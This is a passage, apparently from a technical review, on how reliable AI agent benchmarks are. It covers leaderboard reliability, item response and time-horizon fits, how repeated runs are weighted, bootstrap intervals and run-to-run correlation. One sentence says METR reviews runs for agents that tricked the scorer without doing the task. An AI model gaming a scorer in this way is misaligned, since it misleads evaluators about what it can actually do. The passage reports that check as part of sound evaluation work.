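In the example of two agents with a correlation of 0.8, I is 1/30 and W is 1/12. If the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, A is 0.01. One run on each of 100 tasks then gives a reliability of 0.90, five runs on each give 0.95, and one run on each of 500 tasks gives 0.98. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, the same three designs give 0.44, 0.64 and 0.79, so the reliability of a leaderboard depends on which agents are on it as well as on the benchmark.

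### A study of agent leaderboards

*Agent Evaluation Reliability: More Tasks Won't (Always) Fix an Agent Leaderboard* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) applied the theory to 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that covers coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. This part of the data has 1,117 tasks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two.

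The researchers treated the scaffold as a separate source of variation so they could study models as well as complete agents. They fitted a logistic model, which measures variance in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing). Across the nine benchmarks, the variance split as follows.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between benchmarks | 30% |
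| Differences between tasks within a benchmark | 30% |
| Residual, including run-to-run luck | 17% |
| Scaffolds suited to particular tasks | 5.5% |
| Models suited to particular tasks | 4% |
| Overall differences between scaffolds | 4% |
| Overall differences between models | 3% |
| Other interactions | 7% |

The 17% residual mixes run-to-run luck with real strengths and weaknesses of particular combinations of model, scaffold and task, because the leaderboard rarely has two runs of the same combination. Its size also depends on the statistical method, because a logistic model fixes the residual variance by convention. When the researchers fitted a linear model to the raw passes and failures, the residual was 42%. The study therefore can't show how much repeated runs would improve these leaderboards.

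Its main finding concerns extra tasks. Rankings of complete agents were already reliable on every benchmark, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models, which are meant to hold across scaffolds, were less reliable, with coefficients from 0.148 to 0.841. The table shows six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent ranking | Model ranking | Model ranking with unlimited tasks |
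|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.10. This is because each benchmark has results from only two or three scaffolds, and some models work better with one scaffold than another. A model that suits those scaffolds keeps its advantage on every new task. To reduce this error, evaluators need to test the same models with more scaffolds.

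Extra runs can't get past this ceiling either. In the formula Hardy and colleagues use, repeats could shrink only the part of the residual that comes from luck, and extra tasks shrink that part too. Their result supports adding scaffolds, but not replacing new tasks with repeats.

The ceiling doesn't apply to complete agents, since the scaffold is part of what the leaderboard ranks. Their rankings are already reliable, so adding tasks helps little. But the coefficient describes the whole field, both weak and strong agents, so two agents ranked next to each other near the top may still score too closely to tell apart.

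A reliable ranking also doesn't guarantee a reliable score. An easier set of tasks can raise every agent's score without changing the order, which matters if a company or regulator compares the score with a fixed threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that models' absolute scores were less reliable than their rankings on all nine benchmarks. On several, the coefficient stayed near zero even as the projected number of tasks grew.

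More tasks do help a general ranking of models if they come from different benchmarks. The researchers project that spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would reach 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These projections rest on few scaffolds and some rough estimates. For example, the agreement between model rankings from different scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web is estimated at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

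The researchers also used the existing results to test smaller designs, drawing 15 tasks per benchmark at random 500 times. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks, at an estimated saving of 82%. Despite this high correlation, the top-ranked model was different in 17% of the draws, so the smaller test is less suitable for a reader who mainly wants to know which model comes first.

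## What do repeated runs change in an item response fit?

A benchmark average counts a pass on an easy task the same as a pass on a hard one. An item response model accounts for difficulty and places agents and tasks on one scale. Peters and Payne proposed three to five seeds per task to reduce the variance of this kind of fit. How much the repeats help depends on how the researcher enters them into the model and which tasks the agent repeats.

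### Ability, difficulty and slope

The simplest item response model is the Rasch model. It gives each agent one number, its ability θ, and each task one number, its difficulty b. The agent's chance of passing the task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(θ - b)))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two units and 95% at three. At one, two and three units below the difficulty, the chances are 27%, 12% and 5%.

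To fit the model, the researcher searches for the abilities and difficulties that would make the observed table of passes and failures most probable. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the researcher also has to fix a zero point, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

In the Rasch model, if all agents attempt the same tasks equally often, an agent's fitted ability depends only on its total number of passes. The model therefore ranks the agents in the same order as their average scores and, like those scores, does not measure consistency.

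The two-parameter logistic model adds a slope a for each task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

A task with a steep slope separates agents just below its difficulty from agents just above it. An agent one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if the slope, a, is 2, but only 62% if a is 0.5. A task with an unreliable scorer may have a slope near zero, because strong and weak agents pass it about equally often.

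A task's slope is harder to estimate than its difficulty. If eleven agents attempt a task once each, the researcher has to estimate both from eleven pass-or-fail results. Five runs per agent give 55 results and reduce the effect of luck, but those results still come from only eleven levels of ability. The researcher needs more agents to measure the curve at more levels.

### Human completion time as difficulty

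In the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, replaced the fitted difficulty with the time a skilled human needs:

p = sigmoid(β × (log h - log t))

Sigmoid is the same S-shaped function as before, 1 / (1 + exp(-x)). The human time t is known before any agent runs, so the fit estimates only two numbers for each agent, the slope β and the 50% time horizon h. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so p is one half.

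The formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a failure, which equal (h/t) to the power β. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task, a 67% chance of passing, and odds of 1 to 2 on a four-hour task, a 33% chance. Its chance of passing is 80% on 30-minute tasks. With a slope of 0.5, it would have an 80% chance only on tasks of seven and a half minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

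Using human time also means that one agent's horizon does not depend on how other agents performed, as it can in an ordinary item response fit. Replacing fitted difficulty with human time has some support from *BRIDGE*, which found that fitted difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time (cited in Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Psychometrics*). But tasks that take humans the same time can still differ widely in difficulty for an AI, and a curve based on time alone gives them all the same p.

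### Three ways to enter the repeats

Suppose an agent passes k of its n runs on a task. The researcher can reduce the n runs to a single pass or fail by majority vote. The item response fit is then the same as if the agent had run the task once and got that result.

The second option is a binomial count, in which the pair contributes

k log p + (n - k) log(1 - p)

to the log-likelihood, the quantity that the fit maximizes. Each run counts separately, so a pair with five runs has five times the weight of a pair with one.

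The third option is the one METR uses. It takes the success rate S = k/n, and the pair contributes

w × (S log p + (1 - S) log(1 - p))

The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes. This stops large families from dominating the fit. The weight does not depend on the number of runs.

| Result | Majority vote | Binomial count | Success rate |
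|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | One pass | One pass | 100%, weight w |
| 5 of 5 | One pass | Five passes | 100%, weight w |
| 3 of 5 | One pass | Three passes, two failures | 60%, weight w |
| 2 of 5 | One failure | Two passes, three failures | 40%, weight w |

If every pair has the same number of runs, fitting binomial counts gives the same estimates as fitting success rates, apart from the family weights. With five runs per pair, for example, using counts multiplies the whole log-likelihood by five, which doesn't change where it peaks.

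The two methods give different estimates when tasks have unequal numbers of runs, as happens when some runs crash. Suppose an agent passes five of five runs on one task and fails its only run on another, and both tasks take a human an hour. The binomial count pools the runs, and five passes in six gives an 83% chance of success on tasks of that length. The success-rate method averages 100% and 0% to get 50%. If the two tasks were equally hard for the agent, the binomial count would make better use of the data. If their difficulty differs, the five passes are mostly evidence about the first task, and it makes sense to weight the tasks equally. A beta-binomial likelihood, which allows runs of the same task to be correlated, gives an estimate between the two.

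The binomial count can also make the fit look too certain, because it treats repeated runs of a task as independent observations, a mistake Miller warns against. With five runs per task, a standard error calculated from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak shrinks by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five.

When the fit uses success rates, extra runs still improve it by making each S more accurate, but they don't give the data more weight relative to the other terms in the formula. Until March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes. In a binomial fit, more runs would gradually have outweighed this penalty, but in METR's fit it kept its full strength regardless of the number of runs. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

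### What a majority vote does to the scale

A majority vote discards the difference between three passes and five, and it exaggerates the gaps between agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties. An agent whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty passes a single run 73% of the time, but it passes a majority of five runs 88% of the time. In the Rasch model, an 88% pass rate corresponds to a gap of two units, so fitting the model to majority votes would make the gap look about twice as large as it is.

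The same effect would distort a time horizon. For an agent with a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Reducing five runs to a majority vote would raise the 80% horizon to about half the 50% horizon, even though the agent had not become more reliable. This calculation assumes that all tasks of a given length are equally hard. The distortion is smaller if the agent nearly always passes some tasks of that length and nearly always fails the others.

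Ties cause another problem when the number of runs is even. Ge and colleagues count a success rate of 50% or more as a pass. Under that rule, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run gets a pass in 69% of sets of four runs.

They compared majority votes with binomial counts, which count every attempt separately, on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher predicted probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A Rasch model fitted to all the results scored 0.932 with majority votes and about 0.02 less with binomial counts. The models that had to predict the difficulty of unseen tasks scored about the same either way.

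The small drop doesn't show that the binomial fit is worse. When an agent passes some runs of a task and fails others, the model gives all of those runs the same probability, so it can't rank the passes above the failures. The majority vote removes these mixed results from the test as well as from the fit, which makes the test easier. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so stretching the scale wouldn't change it. The comparison supports using majority votes to predict which tasks are harder, but not to estimate how much harder they are.

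### How much a repeated run adds

A run tells the researcher most about an agent's ability when its result is hard to predict. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. For one pair with n runs, the information about ability is

n × a² × p(1 - p)

Here, a is the slope of the curve, which is set to 1 in the table. If the runs are independent and the difficulties are known, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the information summed over all tasks.

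| Success probability | Information, one run | Information, five runs | Standard error from 100 such tasks, one run each | Standard error, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Five runs of a task that the agent passes 95% of the time add slightly less information about the agent's ability than one run of a task it passes half the time. An evaluator who wants a precise estimate of that ability should therefore repeat tasks the agent passes about half the time before easy or nearly impossible ones.

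The evaluator doesn't know in advance which tasks those are, but can update the estimate during the evaluation. Ge and colleagues did this on SWE-bench Verified with 30 agents whose results they had held out. After each task, they re-estimated the agent's ability and chose the next task to maximize p(1 - p). Their starting estimate, based on how the agent's model and scaffold had performed in other combinations, was off by 0.79 units on average. When they instead started from almost no assumption and chose tasks at random, they needed about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate.

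The information formula overstates the value of repeats when the curve doesn't fit every task. Suppose the evaluator has 100 tasks that follow the GPT-5 pattern, in which about two thirds of tasks always end the same way. One run per task gives a standard error of 0.20. For five runs the formula gives 0.09, but the true standard error is about 0.17, because repeating a task that always ends the same way adds almost nothing. With a slope of 1, the typical error in the time horizon is about 22% with one run and 19% with five, not the 9% the formula implies.

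### Tasks that nobody solves

An ordinary item response fit cannot give a finite difficulty estimate for a task that no agent has passed, because raising the difficulty always makes the failures slightly more probable. Adding a prior, an assumption that extreme difficulties are unlikely, produces a finite estimate, but that estimate depends mostly on the prior. The same problem occurs with a task that every agent always passes.

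With repeated runs, fewer tasks go unsolved through bad luck alone. An agent with a 20% success probability fails a single run 80% of the time. The chance that it fails every run is 51% for three runs, 33% for five and 17% for eight. A single success gives the task a finite difficulty estimate, though a rough one.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to repeated runs on 250 tasks. In each task, an agent must find and repair security flaws that the researchers planted in real software, without being told what the flaws are or how many there are. A repair passes only if it blocks the researchers' attacks and the software still works. Eleven agents attempted each task four times, and the researchers modelled each agent's number of passes on a task as a binomial count.

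On each of 20 tasks, all 44 attempts failed, four by each of eleven agents. If every agent had a 20% chance of solving one of these tasks, all 44 attempts would fail about once in 18,000 times, so the task is almost certainly harder than that. With only one attempt per agent, all eleven would fail 9% of the time, which is too often to rule out a 20% chance. But if every agent had a 2% chance, 44 failures in a row would happen 41% of the time. Four runs per agent can therefore separate hard tasks from very hard ones, but not very hard tasks from ones the agents could never solve. Every task has at least one solution, since a reference repair passes all of them.

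The fitted abilities followed the order of the average scores, as they must in a Rasch model with equal run counts. The fit also places agents and tasks on a common scale. On that scale, 66 tasks were above the ability of the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, so even this agent would probably fail them more often than not. The 95% interval for this count was 48 to 78. The researchers calculated it from 300 refits but don't say whether they resampled tasks, runs or both, so it is unclear whether the interval allows for a different choice of tasks.

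Four attempts on each of 250 tasks were not enough to separate the top four agents, whose intervals overlapped. Because the Rasch model used only the totals, the fit also did not show how consistently each agent passed the same task. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 but had mixed results on 66, which gave it a slightly higher average, 67.1% against 64.2%.

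### METR's run counts and bootstrap

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks. The number is approximate because a few runs failed for technical reasons. METR now launches six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs per agent. The current set has 228 tasks, 66 of which take a human only seconds. The figure of 1,000 may exclude these short tasks, since six runs on each of the other 162 would total 972.

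The runs also take up staff time. METR searches them for signs that an agent has tricked the scorer without doing the task, and several people review the suspicious ones. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Going from eight runs per task to six would cut the number of runs by a quarter, and if the pattern seen in GPT-5 held for every task, the standard error of an average score would rise by only about 1%.

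To put an interval around a horizon, Kwa and colleagues used a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates repeating the whole study by drawing new samples from the results already collected. Here each new sample takes three steps:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so some families appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
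3. Within each drawn task, draw runs in the same way.

They then fitted the curve again and recorded the horizon. After 10,000 samples, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons formed the interval.

### Does the bootstrap count run noise twice?

A bootstrap that draws tasks and then draws runs within each task counts some of the luck in the runs twice, which makes the intervals slightly too wide. Success rates differ between tasks partly because of this luck, so drawing tasks already includes its effect along with the real differences in difficulty. Drawing runs within each task then adds the effect of luck again.

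The size of the excess follows from the variance formula for a benchmark score. With n runs per task and an average within-task variance of W, run noise adds W/n to the variance of each task's success rate. Redrawing the runs adds, on average, another W(n - 1)/n². With one run per task, redrawing always returns the same run, so the bootstrap includes run noise only once. It includes the noise 1.5 times with two runs, 1.8 times with five and 1.9 times with eight.

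As runs are added, a larger share of the noise is counted twice, but the noise itself shrinks, so the extra variance is largest with two runs. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for an average score on 100 unrelated tasks. It uses the GPT-5 pattern and Miller's even spread.

| Runs per task | GPT-5 pattern, correct | GPT-5 pattern, runs redrawn | Even spread, correct | Even spread, runs redrawn |
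|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

With three to five runs, the intervals are about 4% to 5% too wide under the GPT-5 pattern and 11% to 13% too wide under the even spread. The effect should be similar in size for a time horizon, even though a time horizon is not a simple average. An evaluator can avoid the extra width by resampling whole tasks and keeping all the runs of each.

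Drawing tasks again within families that the bootstrap has already drawn also counts the differences between related tasks more than once. METR's set has about 80 families with between 1 and 20 tasks each. Tasks usually differ from one another more than repeated runs do, so this repeated counting may widen the intervals more than the run noise does. Redrawing only whole families would avoid both problems.

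The bootstrap can also miss all the run noise on some tasks. If an agent with a 20% chance of success fails all five runs, every resample contains five failures, so the task appears to have no run noise. Other tasks compensate for this on average, but they may not at the long-task end of the scale, where there are few tasks.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared four ways of calculating intervals:

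- simple confidence intervals that ignore the grouping of results
- a bootstrap that redraws individual items
- a bootstrap that redraws whole groups
- a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the variation at each level and pulls extreme estimates from small groups toward the average

The researchers used question-and-answer benchmarks and one agent benchmark. The two methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates that could make two models look different when they weren't. The group bootstrap avoided that mistake, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian model's estimate of how much reasoning helps was four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

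This is a good reason to try a hierarchical model when there are few tasks and runs. It is weaker evidence that the model's estimates are correct, because an estimate can be stable and still wrong, particularly if the stability comes from the model's assumptions. The result also comes from only one agent benchmark, so it may not generalize.

### What more runs can't repair

In a March 2026 note, METR estimated how much its horizons depend on the tasks, the human times and the shape of the curve. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so a four-hour horizon could be anywhere from two to eight hours. If the GPT-5 pattern held throughout, replacing six runs per task with an unlimited number would narrow that factor from 2 to about 1.95.

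The shortage of tasks is worst among long ones. Kwa and colleagues explain that an evaluator needs many tasks of about a given length to measure a horizon of that length. No task in the current set takes longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. An evaluator who ran the few available long tasks more often would learn how well the agent does on them, but not on other tasks of the same length.

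A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set, but it fell 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of machine learning research problems rated at eight hours each. On four of its five problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. METR thinks these successes are genuine. Since Opus 4.6 already passed nearly every run on those four problems, more repeats would hardly change either horizon.

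An unusually easy set of four-hour tasks would lengthen every strong agent's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth of horizons over time than in any one model's horizon.

Extra AI runs also don't correct errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When no human has completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and 80% of those fall within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. This would make the horizons of the strongest models too long.

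METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the human times, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggests that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon should be 25% to 40% shorter. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the data, and METR can't rule out a correction anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Timing more people on the long tasks would reduce the noise in the human times, which more AI runs can't do.

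The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. The logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a very short task, but real agents occasionally do. Each such failure counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

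More runs on the short tasks would measure the rare failures more accurately, but those failures would still affect the shape of the whole fitted curve. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that the data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each model.

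## What does agreement between runs of the same task reveal?

Researchers who fit a curve to agents' results usually treat runs as independent once they account for the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. If the curve gives an agent a 50% chance on a task, five runs should then all end the same way only about 6% of the time, as with five tosses of a fair coin. Real runs agree far more often. The extra agreement shows how much an agent's actual chances vary among tasks where the curve gives it the same chance, and it means that repeated runs add less information to the fit. It is also evidence in a dispute over whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

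### Why runs agree more often than a curve predicts

An item response curve uses one number for the agent's ability and one for the task's difficulty, which can't capture everything that affects how the agent does on that task. An agent may have seen many examples of the software that one task uses, while its scaffold lacks a tool that another task needs. Its real success probability could then be 95% on the first task and 5% on the second, even if the curve gives 50% for both. Every run of a task has the same advantage or handicap, so the runs tend to end the same way.

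The runs may still be independent given each task's real probability of success, meaning that a researcher who knew that probability would learn nothing more about one run from the result of another. The correlation arises because the researcher knows only the curve's 50%. Suppose half of the tasks at that point on the curve have a 95% probability of success and the other half have 5%. The curve is right on average, but two runs of the same task agree about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

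In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian measured the extra agreement using results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. An agent-task pair is unanimous if its recorded runs all passed or all failed. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of pairs would be unanimous if runs were independent and success probabilities followed a logistic curve based on how long each task takes humans. This expected share is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. The actual share was 83%.

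A task may be harder than its human time suggests for every agent, or only for this one. Nguyen and Fithian built a model that allows for both:

1. Each task has a difficulty that can differ from the value its human time predicts. Tasks in the same family share part of the difference.
2. The agent's ability and the task's difficulty give an expected success probability through a logistic curve.
3. The pair's own success probability is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and here has the expected probability as its mean.
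4. The runs are independent passes or failures with that probability.

Under steps 3 and 4, the number of passes follows a beta-binomial distribution. A parameter ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, controls the spread in step 3. If ρ is near 0, every pair's probability is close to the expected one, and if it is near 1, the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails each task. For a given task difficulty, ρ is also the correlation between two runs of the same pair. The fit gives each run less weight when a pair has many runs, because the later runs mostly repeat the information in the first.

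Nguyen and Fithian give no fitted value for ρ, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 60% and 83% comes from tasks that are harder for every agent and how much comes from the strengths and weaknesses of particular agents.

On task families left out of the fit, the model predicted results better than the ordinary logistic curve on all twelve measures. A simpler model with a flexible curve and no ρ also beat the logistic curve on all twelve, so allowing for correlated runs can't explain all of the gain in accuracy. The flexible curve showed that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs on average. An AI therefore needs to improve much less to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

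### How many independent runs are five runs worth?

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview people who live together, because those people tend to give similar answers. Researchers therefore learn less about a country from five interviews in one household than from one interview in each of five households. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out a correction for this, called the design effect, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to repeated answers from language models.

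Let s be the average chance of a pass and ρ the correlation between any two runs of the same task. The result of each run has variance s(1 - s). Each of the n(n - 1) ordered pairs of runs adds a covariance of ρ × s(1 - s). The number of passes in n runs therefore has variance

n × s(1 - s) × (1 + (n - 1) × ρ)

For independent runs, the last factor would be 1. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent runs that would provide the same precision:

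effective runs = n / (1 + (n - 1) × ρ)

| Runs | Effective runs, ρ = 0.1 | Effective runs, ρ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.36 |
| 8 | 4.71 | 1.41 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 1.49 |

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between tasks. It is 0.67 in the GPT-5 pattern. Alexander Barry used 0.1 for one of several alternative fits in METR's March 2026 note, a value he assumed rather than estimated from the data.

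Barry's ρ of 0.1 looks too low for tasks near the horizon. With that ρ and an average chance of success of 50%, all five runs of a task would agree only about 13% of the time, but GPT-5's runs agreed on about two thirds of such tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's ρ should be lower than 0.67, because it measures only the correlation that remains after their model adjusts for each task's difficulty.

The correlation matters when tasks have unequal numbers of runs. For the agent that passed all five runs of one task and failed its only run of another, the binomial count gave 83% and METR's method gave 50%. Weighting each task by its effective runs gives 78% if ρ is 0.1 and 58% if it is 0.67. METR's equal weights are therefore close to the best choice if the correlation is as high as in the GPT-5 pattern.

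These low effective numbers apply only to estimates about tasks in general. For one particular task, each of the five runs counts as a full observation, as long as the task is the only reason their results are alike. A high ρ therefore doesn't make repeats less useful for measuring consistency.

### Shared difficulty and shared conditions

Runs can also agree because they took place under the same conditions, such as a busy hour on the provider's server. Averaging them may then give a misleading estimate even for that one task. An earlier run can affect a later one directly, for example by leaving an account or a file behind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual formulas for repeated trials hold if earlier attempts leave outside systems unchanged.

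Bay and Yearick used published answers to 500 maths problems to separate the effect of shared difficulty from other dependence between attempts. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B, had attempted each problem 256 times in each of five sessions. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a correlation of about 0.40 between attempts at the same problem. Changes in the chance of solving a given problem from one session to the next added only about 0.0007, so running a new session was almost the same as making more attempts in the old one.

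Larger Llama 3 models also made 10,000 attempts at each problem in two maths benchmarks. Because problems differed in difficulty, the correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.41 to 0.61. The 10,000 attempts at a problem therefore gave about as much information about average accuracy as two independent attempts.

These models gave written answers without using tools, so the attempts in a session had fewer conditions in common than an agent's runs do. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) looked for shared conditions in METR's public data. Zhao grouped runs into batches, starting a new batch whenever the gap between start times exceeded an hour, then compared how often two runs of the same task both passed within a batch and across batches.

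Across all models, the extra correlation within a batch was close to zero. It was 0.01 in METR's first data release (95% interval -0.11 to 0.12) and -0.04 in the second (-0.18 to 0.09). However, the test would usually miss a small effect. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the effect only 5% to 13% of the time. Launching runs together probably explains little of the agreement in METR's data as a whole, but Zhao's comparison can't detect influences that were the same in every batch.

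### Tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty

In a February 2026 forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted an item response model in which each task has its own difficulty, centered on the value expected for its length. In this model, an 80% time horizon can mean two things. The typical horizon is the task length at which an agent passes 80% of runs on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it passes 80% of runs across randomly drawn tasks of that length.

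An invented example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are three units easier than average and half are three units harder, and the agent's slope on each task is 1. At its 50% horizon, the agent passes 95% of runs on the easy tasks and 5% on the hard ones. At a quarter of that length, it would pass a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, but it fails most runs on the hard tasks, so its average over both kinds is 58%. The average doesn't reach 80% until task length falls to about one-thirtieth of the 50% horizon.

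Moss found that typical 80% horizons were roughly ten times as long as marginal ones. The gap was even larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose typical horizon was about 21 minutes and marginal horizon about 0.8 minutes. Moss described METR's published 80% horizons as typical ones and concluded that they overstated what agents could do by about a factor of ten.

A METR researcher disputed this in the comments. METR's curve near one hour includes every run on every task of about that length, easy or hard. These differences in difficulty already flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon, so it is closer to a marginal horizon. Moss agreed that "typical" was the wrong description. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. The statistician suspected that Moss's model overstated the spread because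 it included tasks whose human times were only estimates. If an estimated time is too short, the task looks unusually hard for its length.

Repeated runs allow a check that doesn't require estimating each task's difficulty. According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría (2026) used METR's data to fit curves for pass^4, the chance that four runs of a task all succeed. The task length at which this chance is 50% was shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by an average factor of 2.33 in the first data release and 2.39 in the second.

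If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the difference would be much larger. Four independent runs all pass half the time when each has an 84% chance, since 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. An 84% chance corresponds to odds of 5.3 to 1. On a curve with a slope of 0.8, the odds are (h/t) to the power 0.8, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task length. Solving for h/t gives

5.3^(1/0.8) ≈ 8

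An agent with a two-hour horizon would then have an even chance of passing all four runs only on 15-minute tasks. By Merlet Echavarría's ratio, that length is about 50 minutes. The exact slope doesn't change the conclusion. Zhao's fitted slopes for the strongest models range from about 0.6 to 1.1, and even at 1.1 equal difficulty would give a ratio of 4.5. At the opposite extreme, if the agent always passed or always failed each task, the two horizons would be identical.

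### Does an agent become more likely to fail as a task goes on?

The hazard is the rate at which an agent fails at a given point in a task, among the runs that have not failed yet. Researchers measure progress by how many minutes a human would need to get that far. The hazard rises if small mistakes accumulate, and falls if most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start.

As Zhao recounts, Toby Ord observed in 2025 that a constant hazard explained METR's data well. An agent would then have a half-life. If it passed half of one-hour tasks, it would pass a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

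S(t) = exp(-(t/s)^κ)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, s sets the time scale and κ (kappa) sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. In February, Ord dropped the constant-hazard hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazards fall as a task goes on.

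Zhao argues that these curves can't support that conclusion because they combine tasks of different difficulty. For example, an agent might have a half-life of ten minutes on half the tasks (the fragile ones) and never fail on the other half (the safe ones).

| Task length | Fragile tasks passed | Safe tasks passed | Average, one run | Both of two runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 100% | 75% | 62.5% |
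| 20 minutes | 25% | 100% | 62.5% | 53% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 100% | 56% | 51% |

In the single-run average, a quarter of the runs fail in the first ten minutes, a sixth of those left fail in the next ten, and a tenth of those left fail in the ten after that. The hazard appears to fall, even though it is constant on every task, because most runs on fragile tasks fail early and the runs that remain are mostly on safe tasks. Demographers have long known the same effect in populations where the frailest people die first.

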